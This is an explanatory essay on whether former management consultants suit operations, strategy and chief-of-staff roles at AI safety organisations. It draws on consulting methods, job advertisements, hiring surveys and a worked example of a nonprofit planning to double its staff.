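# Former management consultants in operations, strategy and chief-of-staff jobs at AI safety organisations

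## What do consultants do, and which jobs do they take at AI safety organisations?

Strategy consultants advise the leaders of companies and governments on large decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor or how to reorganise a ministry. They work in small teams on projects that last weeks or months, then move on to another client. McKinsey, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain are the best-known firms, and their clients are mostly very large. According to McKinsey's recruiting page *Be in the room where it happens*, 86% of the Forbes Global 500 seek its advice.

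Many consultants leave the industry within a few years. Some now work in non-research jobs at AI safety organisations, which are nonprofits, company teams and public bodies whose main work is reducing serious risks from AI. Those risks range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to systems that escape human control. The jobs are in operations (the hiring, finance, legal, office, event and process work that lets an organisation function and grow), in strategy, or in direct support of an executive, for example as chief of staff. People in the field call such staff generalists, to distinguish them from researchers and engineers.

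Consultants work at several kinds of firm. A 2022 career guide by Agarwalla, Lichy and Grabaak, based on interviews and feedback from more than 15 consultants, distinguishes strategy firms from the Big 4 accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) and from small "boutique" firms that specialise in one industry or function. The Big 4 also sell strategy advice, but more of their work is carrying out plans. The guide rates them as particularly good places to learn operations, so experience there may be more relevant to an operations job than experience at a more famous firm.

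### A project, from the question to the recommendation

Suppose the board of a supermarket chain wants to know whether to buy a smaller rival. A partner at the consulting firm agrees the exact question and the deadline with the board. An engagement manager, who runs the project day to day, then draws an issue tree, a diagram that splits the question into smaller ones that don't overlap and together cover the whole. Two of these might be whether the rival is worth its price and whether the chain could run the extra shops. The manager also writes down a provisional answer before anyone has done much analysis, and the team spends the following weeks testing it.

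Each consultant gets a branch of the tree, or "workstream". Work on a deal includes collecting data on earlier deals, reviewing contracts, studying competitors and estimating what a company is worth, according to McKinsey's *Business Analyst*, an ad for a junior post in the firm's strategy and corporate finance practice. Teams there typically have three to five consultants. A similar ad from McKinsey's risk practice describes teams of two to five, who usually work at the client's site.

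The work then repeats in a loop, according to a contributor to *What is the typical process in an engagement?*, a thread on PrepLounge, a site for people applying to the firms. The consultants do research and interviews and put the results on slides. The manager checks each slide, sends it back for better analysis, and updates both the hypothesis and the "ghost deck", an outline of the final deck (the slides that present the team's argument and recommendation) with gaps for the findings. A partner comments on the draft. Then the manager or partner meets the key people at the client to start winning their support, and regular steering meetings let the client change the project's direction. The final recommendation should therefore contain few surprises for the supermarket's board.

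Georgetown University's *Consulting Careers* gives three to six months as the typical length of a consulting project. 80,000 Hours' *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, an older profile from a nonprofit that offers career advice to people who want to do good, puts it at one to two months. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Improper Pricing on the McKinsey Professional Services Contract* (2019), a critical audit of what US agencies were paying, lists a weekly rate of $167,943 for an engagement manager and two juniors, with more senior people working part-time. At that rate, a twelve-week project costs about $2 million.

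The textbook *An Introduction to Management Consultancy* divides consulting into five steps: identifying the problem, diagnosing it, developing possible solutions, deciding, and implementing the decision. Consultants help with implementation only if the client requests it. Otherwise, the project ends with a slide deck, and someone else implements the decision.

### The ranks, and when people first manage others

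McKinsey, BCG and Bain have much the same ranks but give them different titles. StrategyU, a site by a former McKinsey and BCG consultant, compares the titles, while Bain's *Management Consulting* and BCG's *Generalist Consulting* describe the duties in similar terms. An "associate" is a new graduate at BCG but someone a rank higher at McKinsey, often with an MBA or a doctorate.

| McKinsey | BCG | Bain | Main work |
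|---|---|---|---|
| Business analyst | Associate | Associate consultant | Research, models and slides for one part of a project |
| Associate | Consultant | Consultant | A harder part of the project, often with juniors to guide |
| Engagement manager | Project leader | Manager, then senior manager | Running the team and dealing with the client day to day |
| Associate partner | Principal | Associate partner | Overseeing complex projects, sometimes several at once, and learning to win business |
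| Partner | Partner, then managing director and partner | Partner | Finding clients, advising their leaders and answering for the result |

Accounts differ a little on when people first manage others. StrategyU puts it at the third rank, and says that job is often seen as the hardest in the firm because it is the first to involve handling both the client and a team. At Bain it starts earlier, with senior associate consultants mentoring newer ones and consultants leading cases and the people on them. In the General Services Administration's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule (FSS) Price List* (2024) for BCG, a catalogue of what US agencies can buy from the firm, consultants guide "subteams" and a project leader manages the whole team. People seem to start guiding others' work at the second rank and become responsible for a team at the third.

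The General Services Administration's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2024) for McKinsey sets a minimum of five years' experience for an engagement manager. BCG's equivalent figure is eight, although BCG's *Jobs for Experienced Professionals*, a page for its Swiss offices, gives more than five. StrategyU estimates that 70–80% of those who start in the first two ranks leave before reaching the last rank below partner, and that many start planning their exit two or three years after joining. Someone with two years at McKinsey has therefore probably done a lot of analysis but never run a team.

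Even an engagement manager leads a team only for the length of a project. At McKinsey, a separate "professional development manager" and the analyst decide together which projects the analyst does next, and another senior colleague acts as a long-term mentor. In a nonprofit of 15 people, one person may have to do all of this and recruit the team too.

### The employers

AI safety organisations differ a good deal in what they produce. Research and evaluation nonprofits study how AI systems fail and test what they can do. METR, for example, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco combines technical research with public advocacy and policy work.

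Governance institutes study what governments and companies should do about AI. GovAI, one of the better-known institutes, is building up an office in Washington. Field-building groups, such as 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, bring people into the field through courses, fellowships and career advice. Funders pay for much of this work. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise ministers.

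The last kind of employer is a company building frontier AI (the most capable systems). Its lab strategy team plans priorities, resources and cross-team projects for the company's leaders. This employer is the most like a consulting firm's usual client, with a large budget and products to sell. A strategist's work may also have the loosest connection to safety here, since a plan that helps the company grow doesn't necessarily reduce risk.

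Outside the companies, most of the organisations are small to medium, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a review of management and operations careers in the field. Its example of fast growth is a nonprofit that plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

### The jobs

A chief operating officer (COO) makes an organisation's main decisions with its other leaders, then builds the systems to carry out those decisions. For example, a COO might design a pay policy that lets a nonprofit recruit people whom AI companies also want. In a small organisation the COO may run a hiring round or an event personally, but 80,000 Hours notes that other staff or outside contractors nearly always handle payroll and taxes.

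An operations lead, or director of operations, runs particular functions, often under a COO. They might, for example, write an employee handbook that works as well for 1,000 questions as for 10.

A chief of staff supports one executive, called the principal, by running projects, preparing decisions and sometimes standing in for them. Some chiefs of staff sit in on most of the principal's meetings and handle the inbox. Others take over a piece of the principal's work entirely, for example by leading a hiring round from the first ad to the offer. The Center for AI Safety needs someone who can turn its president's intentions into finished work (*Chief of Staff*, 2026). At a funder, the job can be closer to record-keeping with authority. OpenAI Foundation's *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* covers planning cycles, meeting agendas and decision logs for a small team, and the foundation's other listing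 for the post adds keeping track of grants, projects, hiring and advisers.

A programme manager designs and runs time-limited projects, such as fellowships, workshops or series of publications. Before a fellowship opens, they have to propose what would count as success and how to track it, which is difficult when the aim is to make a future catastrophe less likely.

Strategy staff prepare decisions for leaders to make. Anthropic's *Strategy & Operations, Public Policy & Public Benefit* (2026) advertises a job supporting the heads of its public policy team and the Anthropic Institute. The tasks include writing briefing memos before senior meetings and planning budgets and headcount, and most of them would be familiar to a former consultant. The person hired would work alongside a chief of staff, who handles priorities that cut across the company.

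The titles overlap. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff* acts as a "thought partner" to the executive director and builds up the Washington office's operations as it grows, possibly to dozens of people. Another organisation might well call that person a COO.

### Context and mission alignment

Hiring managers in this field use two phrases that outsiders easily confuse. "Context" is knowledge of AI safety's arguments, organisations and disagreements. "Mission alignment" is how far a candidate shares an organisation's aims. (It has nothing to do with the alignment of AI systems, which means getting an AI to do what people intend.)

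A person can have mission alignment or context without the other. Someone who read a book about AI last month and is now very worried about human extinction has plenty of mission alignment but very little context. A journalist who has covered the field for ten years and thinks the danger is overblown has context but not mission alignment. Interviewers may still find the two hard to tell apart, because candidates who care about the problem have usually read about it, and those who haven't may seem not to care.

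80,000 Hours argues that context matters mostly for judgement. A team that expects an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) to threaten human survival within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary charity, and a COO who doesn't follow the reasoning will keep making decisions that look sensible but that nobody there wants. Its case for mission alignment is more about trust and culture, because people do better work, and enjoy it more, when they believe in the aim. 80,000 Hours compares this with joining a political party.

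An organisation can teach a new hire context through reading groups, conferences and mentoring, though busy staff often don't want to spend the time. It's much less clear that anyone can teach a new hire to share the mission, or should try. Someone building HR or IT systems typically needs less context than a chief of staff, who can need a great deal because the work includes making decisions for someone else. In Jobera (2026), a repost of the Center for AI Safety's ad, the chief of staff sometimes makes decisions on the president's behalf, with enough context to be "directionally right".

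The context a new hire needs is also partly specific to each organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned of extinction from superhuman AI, has a detailed worldview that shapes everything it does. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, works across many topics and has less of an institutional view. Understanding how people think at one is therefore only limited help at the other.

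### Whether the training carries over

One expert told 80,000 Hours that a COO's job in AI safety often resembles what strategy consultants do in other industries, which is to figure out what is happening, how things work and how to improve the processes. The difference, in this account, is that the COO stays to lead the implementation. This is one unnamed person's judgement, reported by an organisation that wants experienced people to apply, but the overlap with a consulting project is easy to see.

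The goals are less familiar. The supermarket's directors may argue about the rival chain, but they all want the company to make money. People in AI safety disagree about what they should be trying to achieve, and a new COO can't settle that with a better spreadsheet model. They disagree, for instance, about whether to help AI companies build safer systems or stop them from building the most powerful ones.

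Results are also harder to see. Two or three years after the purchase, the supermarket's accounts will give at least some idea of whether it paid off. A group that trains safety researchers can count its graduates, but it can't tell whether they have prevented any disasters. 80,000 Hours says the field's problems have few feedback loops, so people have little past work to learn from.

Consultants often lack clear feedback too, though. The team has usually left by the time anyone knows whether its advice was good, and it quickly learns only whether the client found the advice convincing. When the GSA Office of Inspector General asked the official in charge of McKinsey's US government contract what the firm had to deliver, he couldn't point to any clause that held it to a specific task. Consultants may therefore be more used to working without clear measures of success than the contrast suggests,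 but it is unclear whether this has taught them good judgement or only confidence.

It is unclear how well training in advising large clients prepares someone to run part of a small organisation whose goals are disputed and whose results are hard to measure, because there is little direct evidence on how former consultants perform in these jobs. The available evidence is mostly the judgement of advisers and hiring managers, along with surveys, job ads, individual careers and research from other sectors.

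## What do the job advertisements ask for, and are candidates scarce?

Job ads are fairly good evidence of what employers want, because employers write them before they know who will apply. But ads also list things employers would like but don't insist on. GovAI and Anthropic, for example, both encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. Ads also don't show who got the job or how well they did it.

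### Two jobs at nonprofits

In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a chief of staff with 5–12 years in chief-of-staff, programme management, business operations or "comparable senior operational roles". The ad doesn't mention consulting. Someone with six years at Bain could argue that running client teams is comparable, but someone who left after two years as an analyst would have too little experience even if consulting counted.

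Some of the work would be familiar to an engagement manager. The chief of staff runs a weekly meeting of the executives and another of the team leads, pushes both groups towards decisions and checks that people do what they agreed to. The job also includes work that is less like consulting, such as controlling the president's calendar, mediating between executives who disagree, and building processes good enough for the organisation to run for two weeks or more without the president.

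The Center for AI Safety doesn't list knowledge of AI safety or interest in it among the requirements. It mentions context only in the duties, as something the chief of staff needs when making decisions for the president. The Center may have checked for it later in the hiring process. It has since filled the job, according to its careers page.

GovAI sets no minimum number of years for its DC chief of staff and doesn't mention consulting. It calls judgement the heart of the role and cares less about operational polish, which it thinks a new hire can develop. That should suit a good consultant, and so should one of the main duties, recommending changes to GovAI's approach to research, reputation and talent. But GovAI also wants a strong sense of how US policymaking works and a record of operating effectively in Washington, which most consultants don't have.

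### Jobs at the AI companies

The companies mention consulting far more often, especially for commercial jobs. Anthropic's *Strategy & Operations Manager, Product Partnerships* would analyse deals for data and content that could improve the company's products. The tasks include researching the industry, building valuation models and presenting recommendations to executives. A consultant who had worked on the supermarket's purchase of its rival would find nearly all of this work familiar. Anthropic says applicants don't need a technical understanding of AI.

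In *Strategy & Operations, Office of CCO*, an ad for its chief commercial officer's staff, Anthropic lists management consulting first among the backgrounds it wants. It also asks for comfort with "structured frameworks", and the job includes urgent workstreams lasting a week or two each. Anthropic's *Strategy & Operations, Applied AI* (2026) is a little stricter. Consulting counts towards the minimum qualifications, but applicants also need direct experience in a commercial role, such as partnerships or work with customers. OpenAI accepts consulting towards the eight years of experience it wants from a strategy and operations lead who supports its sales teams. Anthropic's requirements are lowest for a job managing data operations, for which it asks for three years in operations, consulting or similar work.

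Google DeepMind has the jobs that most resemble consulting. Its ad for a *Strategy and Operations Principal*, which came down in September 2025, describes the work as "in-house consulting projects" for the company's leaders. The ad for *Strategy and Special Projects, Office of the CEO*, a year-long contract, lists strategy consulting as one suitable background, along with entrepreneurship and venture capital. The *Tech Strategy Product Manager* would model how Google should use its computing power and help write presentations for senior vice-presidents. Consulting experience counts for this job too, but applicants also need deep experience with machine learning, computing infrastructure or large-scale data modelling, which probably excludes most generalist consultants.

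A few of the jobs are closer to safety work. Anthropic's *Technical Program Management, Alignment* is a job on a small team that runs projects for the company's alignment researchers, and it may be the best match for a consultant who wants to work on safety directly. The person hired handles three or four projects at once, such as organising an evaluation of a model to a tight deadline. Anthropic wants people who can take a vague problem, define a goal and break it into steps, and who prefer writing one page to writing five. It gives consulting as an example of a suitable background. Familiarity with AI safety research helps but isn't required. However, applicants should already have built and managed a team, programme or function from scratch, which many consultants haven't done.

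OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* combines the jobs of chief of staff and programme manager at a small internal think tank on the long-term effects of AI. The main task is to turn open-ended goals into plans with owners, deadlines and decision points, much as an engagement manager does at a consultancy. OpenAI also wants someone who can tell when a new process would only get in the way.

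Policy jobs ask for different experience, and two of Anthropic's ads for them don't mention consulting. The ad for *Chief of Staff, National Security Policy* asks for deep knowledge of national security, government or AI policy, and a record of managing people well. The ad for the job supporting Anthropic's public policy team and the Anthropic Institute asks for people who have already worked in policy, government or frontier technology.

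Anthropic's advertisement for a *Strategy & Operations Lead, Core Tech* is the clearest about what an employer might want from a former consultant. The job is to plan budgets and staffing for the company's engineering teams. A consulting background is an advantage if the applicant has "since translated" it into operating roles, so Anthropic would prefer that consultants get operating experience elsewhere first. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Strategic Operations Lead, Coding, Thinking, and Research* has even stricter requirements, and consulting isn't among the minimum qualifications.

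| Employer and job | Experience wanted | Mentions consulting? | Tasks most like consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, chief of staff | 5–12 years in senior operational roles | No | Running meetings that lead to decisions |
| GovAI, DC chief of staff | No minimum; a record in Washington | No | Recommending changes of strategy |
| Anthropic, alignment programme manager | 5+ years as chief of staff, in programme management or in operations | Yes, as an example | Scoping vague problems; running short projects |
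| Anthropic, policy operations | 7+ years as chief of staff or in operations, strategy or programmes | No | Briefing memos; budget and headcount plans |
| Anthropic, national security chief of staff | No minimum; subject knowledge and management | No | Turning strategy into work plans |
| Anthropic, core technology lead | 10+ years in operations, strategy or as chief of staff | Yes, if followed by operating roles | Forecasts and capacity models |
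| Anthropic, product partnerships | 5+ years in strategy, operations or programmes | Yes | Valuation models; competitor research |
| OpenAI, Strategic Futures | 5+ years in any of several fields | Yes | Work plans; executive briefings |
| Google DeepMind, technology strategy | 5+ years in product management, consulting or corporate strategy | Yes | Scenario models; presentations |
| Google DeepMind, operations lead | 15 years leading programmes, 10 in business operations | Not in the minimum | Running programmes |

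Judging by these ads, consulting experience counts most in commercial or corporate work, and least where an employer wants knowledge of a particular subject or years of running an organisation. But the sample is small and hand-picked, with only two ads from nonprofits. An employer that doesn't mention consulting may still be happy to hire a consultant.

### Who is scarce?

People in the field don't complain of too few applicants. GovAI's fellowship, which prepares people to work on AI policy, gets nearly 20,000 applications a year and takes a little over 100 people. In an April 2026 forum post, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova and Bates report that ads for non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. They define these as strong mission alignment, meaningful context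 and general competence.

That would be a severe shortage, but the figure is an impression rather than a count. Topaz and colleagues base it on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They also use the post to announce a three-month training programme for generalists, so they stand to gain if readers agree that generalists are scarce, though they presumably started the programme because they believed in the shortage.

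Their comparison with research is less convincing. They count about 20 research fellowships with 2,000–2,500 fellows a year, against about seven programmes for everyone else, with around 300 fellows. But they also estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred people in other roles, so the numbers of trainees look fairly similar relative to the size of each group. A better argument is that, by their estimate, the main routes into field-building lead to only five to ten hires a year.

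80,000 Hours has somewhat broader evidence from its 2025 survey of 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists great chiefs of staff among the people these leaders find hardest to hire, along with people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens with AI context. Barnes doesn't report how many of the 38 named each group, so it's hard to tell whether most organisations struggle to hire chiefs of staff or only a handful do.

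The survey also suggests that the shortage may not be simply a lack of senior people. Several respondents told 80,000 Hours that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience could be ready to hire after a BlueDot course or a fellowship. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, asks for 5–12 years of experience. Barnes was writing to encourage job hunters, and the respondents were talking about jobs in general, so chief-of-staff jobs may well have stricter requirements.

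AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) suggests that employers mostly advertise for experienced people. The site counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, using the employers' own hiring systems. About 46% had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 of the 69 ads gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The method counts every chief of staff as senior, whatever the ad asks for, and leaves out jobs that employers fill through their networks. It also measures only demand, so it doesn't show whether senior jobs are hard to fill.

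MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering safety research, found a clearer shortage of senior people, but mostly in research. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. Many technical organisations had too few senior researchers available to supervise junior ones, so they hired only people who could already work with little help. Teichman also reports growing demand for "Amplifiers", who support research, manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action. Some consultants could probably do this work. Teichman told a commenter that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the previous report, from 2024, had held up.

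Some of the larger organisations in the MATS Research interviews had room for more staff but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount, rather than a lack of candidates.

The most specific account of the shortage in operations is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post that reviews about three years of published material. It distinguishes "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or talent. Organisations can usually hire outsiders for hard ops, but they tend to want familiarity with AI safety for soft ops. This puts former consultants at a disadvantage, since most of them aren't accountants or lawyers and would be applying for soft ops jobs.

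The author thinks employers want people in senior operations jobs to be both experienced and committed to the mission, but the candidates are mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". This seems to me the most plausible description of the shortage, and it fits both the ads and the 80,000 Hours survey.

There is little evidence for this, though. For operations, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff, some other unpublished data and anecdotes. Its author had been around the field for only four months and warns that much of the published material comes from MATS and a few other prolific writers. When these sources agree, they may be repeating each other.

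The author also found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders, and no solid evidence that it lacks founders.

### What employers can't learn from their own hiring

Some of the apparent shortage may come from how organisations recruit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are "close to no pools of candidates" with field-building experience outside the AI safety community. Questioned by a commenter, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings them together and their job titles probably don't include the word "field-building". Another commenter disagreed, saying that the environmental, labour and health movements, among others, have done this work for decades and employ tens of thousands of people in it. If that is right, better recruiting might solve part of the problem.

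An organisation that rejects candidates for lacking context on AI safety should expect many unsuitable applications if it leaves this out of the advertised requirements, as the Center for AI Safety did.

Pay could be another cause. GovAI offers $148,000–205,000 for its chief of staff in Washington, while Anthropic offers $295,000–345,000 for one in the same city. A nonprofit that can't find anyone suitable at its salary might find several people if it paid what Anthropic does. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the Center for AI Safety offers $220,000–345,000, which is close to what the companies pay, not counting any shares.

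Employers could help with some of this by publishing how many applicants reached the final round, how long jobs stayed open and how many candidates turned down an offer. But they would still know only how the people they hired turned out. An organisation that rejects every experienced consultant with little context can't tell whether they would have picked it up in a few months or struggled for years. To find out, some organisations would have to hire a few of them and compare their work with that of colleagues from inside the field.

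## Does structured problem solving work on AI safety's questions?

A consultant who knows little about AI safety has to offer some other strength, and people usually suggest structured thinking. Agarwalla and colleagues' guide lists it among consultants' transferable skills. Consulting firms also select for it through case interviews, in which candidates break an unfamiliar business problem into parts and do quick mental arithmetic. The consultants who contributed to the guide had each practised 10 to 20 cases.

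There don't seem to be any studies of how well structured problem solving works at AI safety organisations. The evidence is mostly consultants' own accounts, plus a textbook that is fairly critical of parts of the method and some experiments with diagrams like the ones consultants draw.

### How the method works

Consultants start by writing down the exact question. In McKinsey's *How to master the seven-step problem-solving process*, a 2019 podcast, senior partner Hugo Sarrazin gives "Can we grow in Japan?" as an example of a question that is too vague. The team needs to know which product, customers or sales channel the client means. Sarrazin says that when people try to agree on a definition at the first meeting, they find they have completely different ideas of why they are there. Charles Conn, a former partner, would also ask how soon the client needs the answer, how precise it has to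 be and which options are off limits.

The next step is to draw an issue tree. A team that wants to know why a company's profits have fallen can split profit into revenue and costs, then revenue into price and quantity, and costs into fixed and variable. Consultants call a tree with no overlaps or gaps "MECE" (mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive). Barbara Minto, who joined McKinsey in 1963 and taught its consultants to write, coined the abbreviation, though she credits Aristotle with the idea in McKinsey's profile of her, *Barbara Minto*. *Cracked it!* (Garrette, Phelps and Sibony, 2018) suggests checking for gaps by adding a branch called "others" and seeing whether anything belongs in it.

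The team then drops most of the branches, based on how much each one affects the result and how far anyone can change it. Conn once worked on how a foundation could save Pacific salmon. Ocean conditions mattered a lot, but the foundation couldn't change them, so it concentrated on fish habitats and fishing practices.

The team also has to test its provisional answer. Garrette and colleagues distinguish an issue tree, which consists of questions, from a "hypothesis pyramid", which consists of statements that must be true if the answer is right. With statements, the team can see what would prove its answer wrong. Suppose the supermarket chain should buy its rival only if it can run the extra shops at a profit. If an analysis showed that it couldn't, the chain shouldn't buy, however cheap the rival is, so the team should do that analysis early. *Building the Solution*, a set of notes on McKinsey's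 approach, recommends working out for each issue which analyses would prove or disprove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, the team should then still have enough information to find a better one.

Finally, the team turns its findings into a recommendation. Minto's "pyramid principle" puts the main point at the top, a few reasons below it and the evidence below each reason. Each point must summarise the ones beneath it, and the points in a group must be of the same kind and in a logical order.

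Garrette and colleagues show the difference with a memo about whether an airline should buy five Airbus planes. The first draft follows the order of the research. It praises the plane, goes through maintenance costs, prices and risks, and only near the end recommends against buying. The new version opens by recommending against the purchase, because ordering five planes at once is too risky and a mixed fleet would cost more to run. A chief executive could stop reading there and still know what to do. Minto thinks building the pyramid also helps the writer, because people often don't know what they think until they try to build it.

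Former consultants say the method works in other places too. In *McKinsey Mind*, Rasiel and Friga quote McKinsey alumni at a bank, a start-up and a drug company. Sylvia Mathews, deputy chief of staff to President Clinton, used it to prepare the State of the Union address. Her team put every policy idea into the same format, covering the problem, the possible responses, the money available and the chances of support in Congress. A chief of staff at an AI safety organisation might do fairly similar work. But Rasiel and Friga wrote the book to teach the method, mostly quote people who liked it, and don't show that it improved the policies.

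### A nonprofit that wants to double

Suppose a nonprofit wants to grow from 40 staff to 80 in a year, like the one that 80,000 Hours mentions. The director asks a new chief of staff, a former consultant, whether this is possible. The chief of staff draws a tree with four branches: whether the money is available, whether there are enough good candidates, whether staff have time to choose between them, and whether managers can look after the new hires. The starting hypothesis is that a shortage of good candidates is the problem.

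| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hires needed, if 4 people leave | 80 − 40 + 4 | 44 |
| Offers, if 80% of people accept | 44 ÷ 0.8 | 55 |
| Finalists, at one offer for every four | 55 × 4 | 220 |
| Staff time, at six hours per finalist | 220 × 6 | 1,320 hours |

The hypothesis looks reasonable. The nonprofit needs 220 finalists for 44 jobs, or five per job, and Topaz and colleagues think that usually no more than five people meet the core requirements for a non-research job. Judging the finalists would take 1,320 hours, which is less than a week each if all 40 staff share the work. But if only the five most senior people can do it, each loses 264 hours, or more than six working weeks. Hiring could therefore also stall at the final round, even if plenty of good people apply.

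The chief of staff can also work out which changes would help. If 90% of people accepted their offers instead of 80%, perhaps because the salary was higher, the nonprofit would need 49 offers and 1,176 hours. If it screened candidates better before the final stage, so that one finalist in three got an offer, it would need 990 hours. A better work test (a sample task of the job) might therefore save more time than a higher salary. Training another five people to assess finalists would halve the load on the senior staff.

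The last branch is the hardest to estimate in hours. If the four people who leave are all existing staff, 44 of the 80 people at the end of the year will have been there for less than a year. Someone has to teach them how people at the organisation think, and the five people who have been busy interviewing are probably best able to do that.

This is a good use of a former consultant. The memo to the director could open with the conclusion that doubling is possible if the nonprofit trains more assessors before advertising the jobs, and the director could act on that the same day.

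Whether the nonprofit should double is a separate question. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within two years may not want the leaders to spend one of those years recruiting, while someone who expects it in 15 years might prefer to grow slowly and keep standards high.

The chief of staff could try to estimate this too. Suppose hiring and training take up a quarter of the existing staff's work for a year, which is 10 person-years, and the new people get nothing done until the second year. The 40 extra people would then make up the loss in three months. That is 15 months in total, so even the person who expects disaster in two years should support doubling.

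This calculation is useful because it suggests that the date matters less than the two people might have thought. But it assumes that the 80th employee does as much good as the 40th, that a year of work is as valuable later as it is now, and that the organisation's work reduces the danger at all. People in AI safety disagree about all three. If the nonprofit's plan is wrong, doubling its staff may just help it carry out that plan faster.

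### When nobody knows the branches

A consultant who draws a profit tree can rely on arithmetic, because profit is always revenue minus costs. There is no such formula for preventing an AI catastrophe, so it's much harder to know whether a tree for that problem covers everything.

Even the hiring tree may have a gap, because none of its four branches covers how much of the work AI will be able to do by the time the new staff have settled in. 80,000 Hours suggests that people in these jobs should learn to use forecasts of AI progress in their growth plans. A consultant who started from a standard framework for growing a company could easily leave these forecasts out.

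People are also bad at noticing gaps in someone else's tree. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of research from 1978, studied a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. One group of experienced mechanics saw the full diagram, with seven main branches, and another saw it with three branches missing. Both groups estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. The mechanics with the shorter diagram should have assigned all the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only some of them. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for this kind of mistake and attributed much of it to availability, the tendency to underrate causes that don't easily come to mind.

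Mechanics see broken cars every week, but nobody has seen an AI system cause human extinction, so a newcomer could think the "others" branch of a tree is empty when it isn't. The comparison is imperfect because each mechanic, working alone, judged a finished diagram, while a consulting team argues about its tree as it draws it.

Starting with a hypothesis can make the problem worse. Garrette and colleagues describe Librinova, a French self-publishing company whose investors wanted it to expand abroad and whose chief executive was considering a partnership in Canada. A team that starts from the partnership will study the Canadian market and the partner. A careful team will also look at other countries, but it may never ask whether Librinova should go abroad at all. The team will tend to look for evidence that supports its answer, especially if the client already likes it.

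The same mistake could happen in AI safety. A former consultant whose job is to expand a research fellowship might find an efficient way to recruit 200 fellows without asking whether there are enough senior researchers to supervise them.

Because AI safety organisations get so little feedback, 80,000 Hours recommends more analysis, both early on and throughout a project. That is a point in favour of structured methods, but the lack of feedback also means a consultant could use them badly for years without anyone finding out.

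Research may need more freedom than a logic tree allows. Paul Kenny, one of the alumni in Rasiel and Friga, noticed at GlaxoSmithKline that scientists had found some of the best drugs more by luck than by design. He thought the company could have created more value by considering the market earlier. That may be right for a drug that already exists, but a chief of staff who required every AI safety researcher to predict how their results would be used might prevent some lucky discoveries.

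### How confident are you?

AI safety employers often want a kind of argument that the airline memo doesn't contain. According to 80,000 Hours, they may ask candidates to argue in a probabilistic, transparent and open-minded way. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, calls part of this "reasoning transparency". He advises writers to open with their main conclusions, point out which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

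Minto would presumably agree about opening with the conclusions, but the rest of Muehlhauser's advice is less like a consultant's memo. A consultant writing in the airline style might recommend doubling the nonprofit's staff and give three reasons. Someone following Muehlhauser's advice might say that they are 65% confident, that this depends mostly on whether the money will last, and that their evidence about the money is two conversations with funders.

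Garrette and colleagues advise readers to present the solution and leave out the story of how they found it, because executives don't care how hard the analysis was. That makes sense for an airline, which will soon find out whether the planes it buys pay for themselves. The leaders of an AI safety organisation may have only the reasoning to go on, so they need to know where it is weak and what the writer didn't look at.

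Consultants do use probabilities, however. In McKinsey's *Want better strategies?*, Rob McLean, a retired director of the firm, describes a merger that needs three things to go right. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the merger has only about a 50% chance of succeeding. The same calculation can help check the nonprofit's plan, which might need the funders to pay, enough people to accept and the work to remain useful. But these conditions aren't independent. Rapid progress in AI might bring in more money and also make some of the new jobs pointless.

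McLean also describes a BHP mining investment that would last more than 50 years. The team tested it against a range of exchange rates and iron ore prices two standard deviations above and below the expected level, and found that it would survive even the worst cases. A standard deviation can be calculated for iron ore because it has a long price history, but superhuman AI has no such record, so the numbers have to come mostly from judgement.

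For that reason a consultant might object that "65%" only makes a guess look scientific. This is a fair worry, and it's why Muehlhauser also asks writers what support they have. But vague words can hide disagreement. Two leaders may agree that dangerous AI is "likely soon" when one means a 20% chance within five years and the other means 80%, and they could plan a year's work together before they noticed. Sarrazin's first meeting about Japan is meant to catch much the same kind of disagreement, so a consultant should see the point of the numbers fairly easily.

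The underlying skill, sharp analytical reasoning, isn't unique to AI safety. One expert told 80,000 Hours that Jeff Bezos's letters to shareholders and the business book *Good Strategy, Bad Strategy* were good examples of it.

### Don't good consultants change their minds?

Defenders of the method could say that most of these criticisms apply to people who use it badly. Conn tells McKinsey that a 50-page work plan covering three months is always wrong, because the team will soon learn things that make it outdated. Conn also likes to split a problem in two or three different ways, which should make it easier to spot a missing branch. He wants the youngest people to speak first so that they don't just agree with the boss. McLean says McKinsey's consultants have an "obligation to dissent". One consultant on the BHP project took this so seriously that the rest of the team had to do extra work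 to show that the investment was sound.

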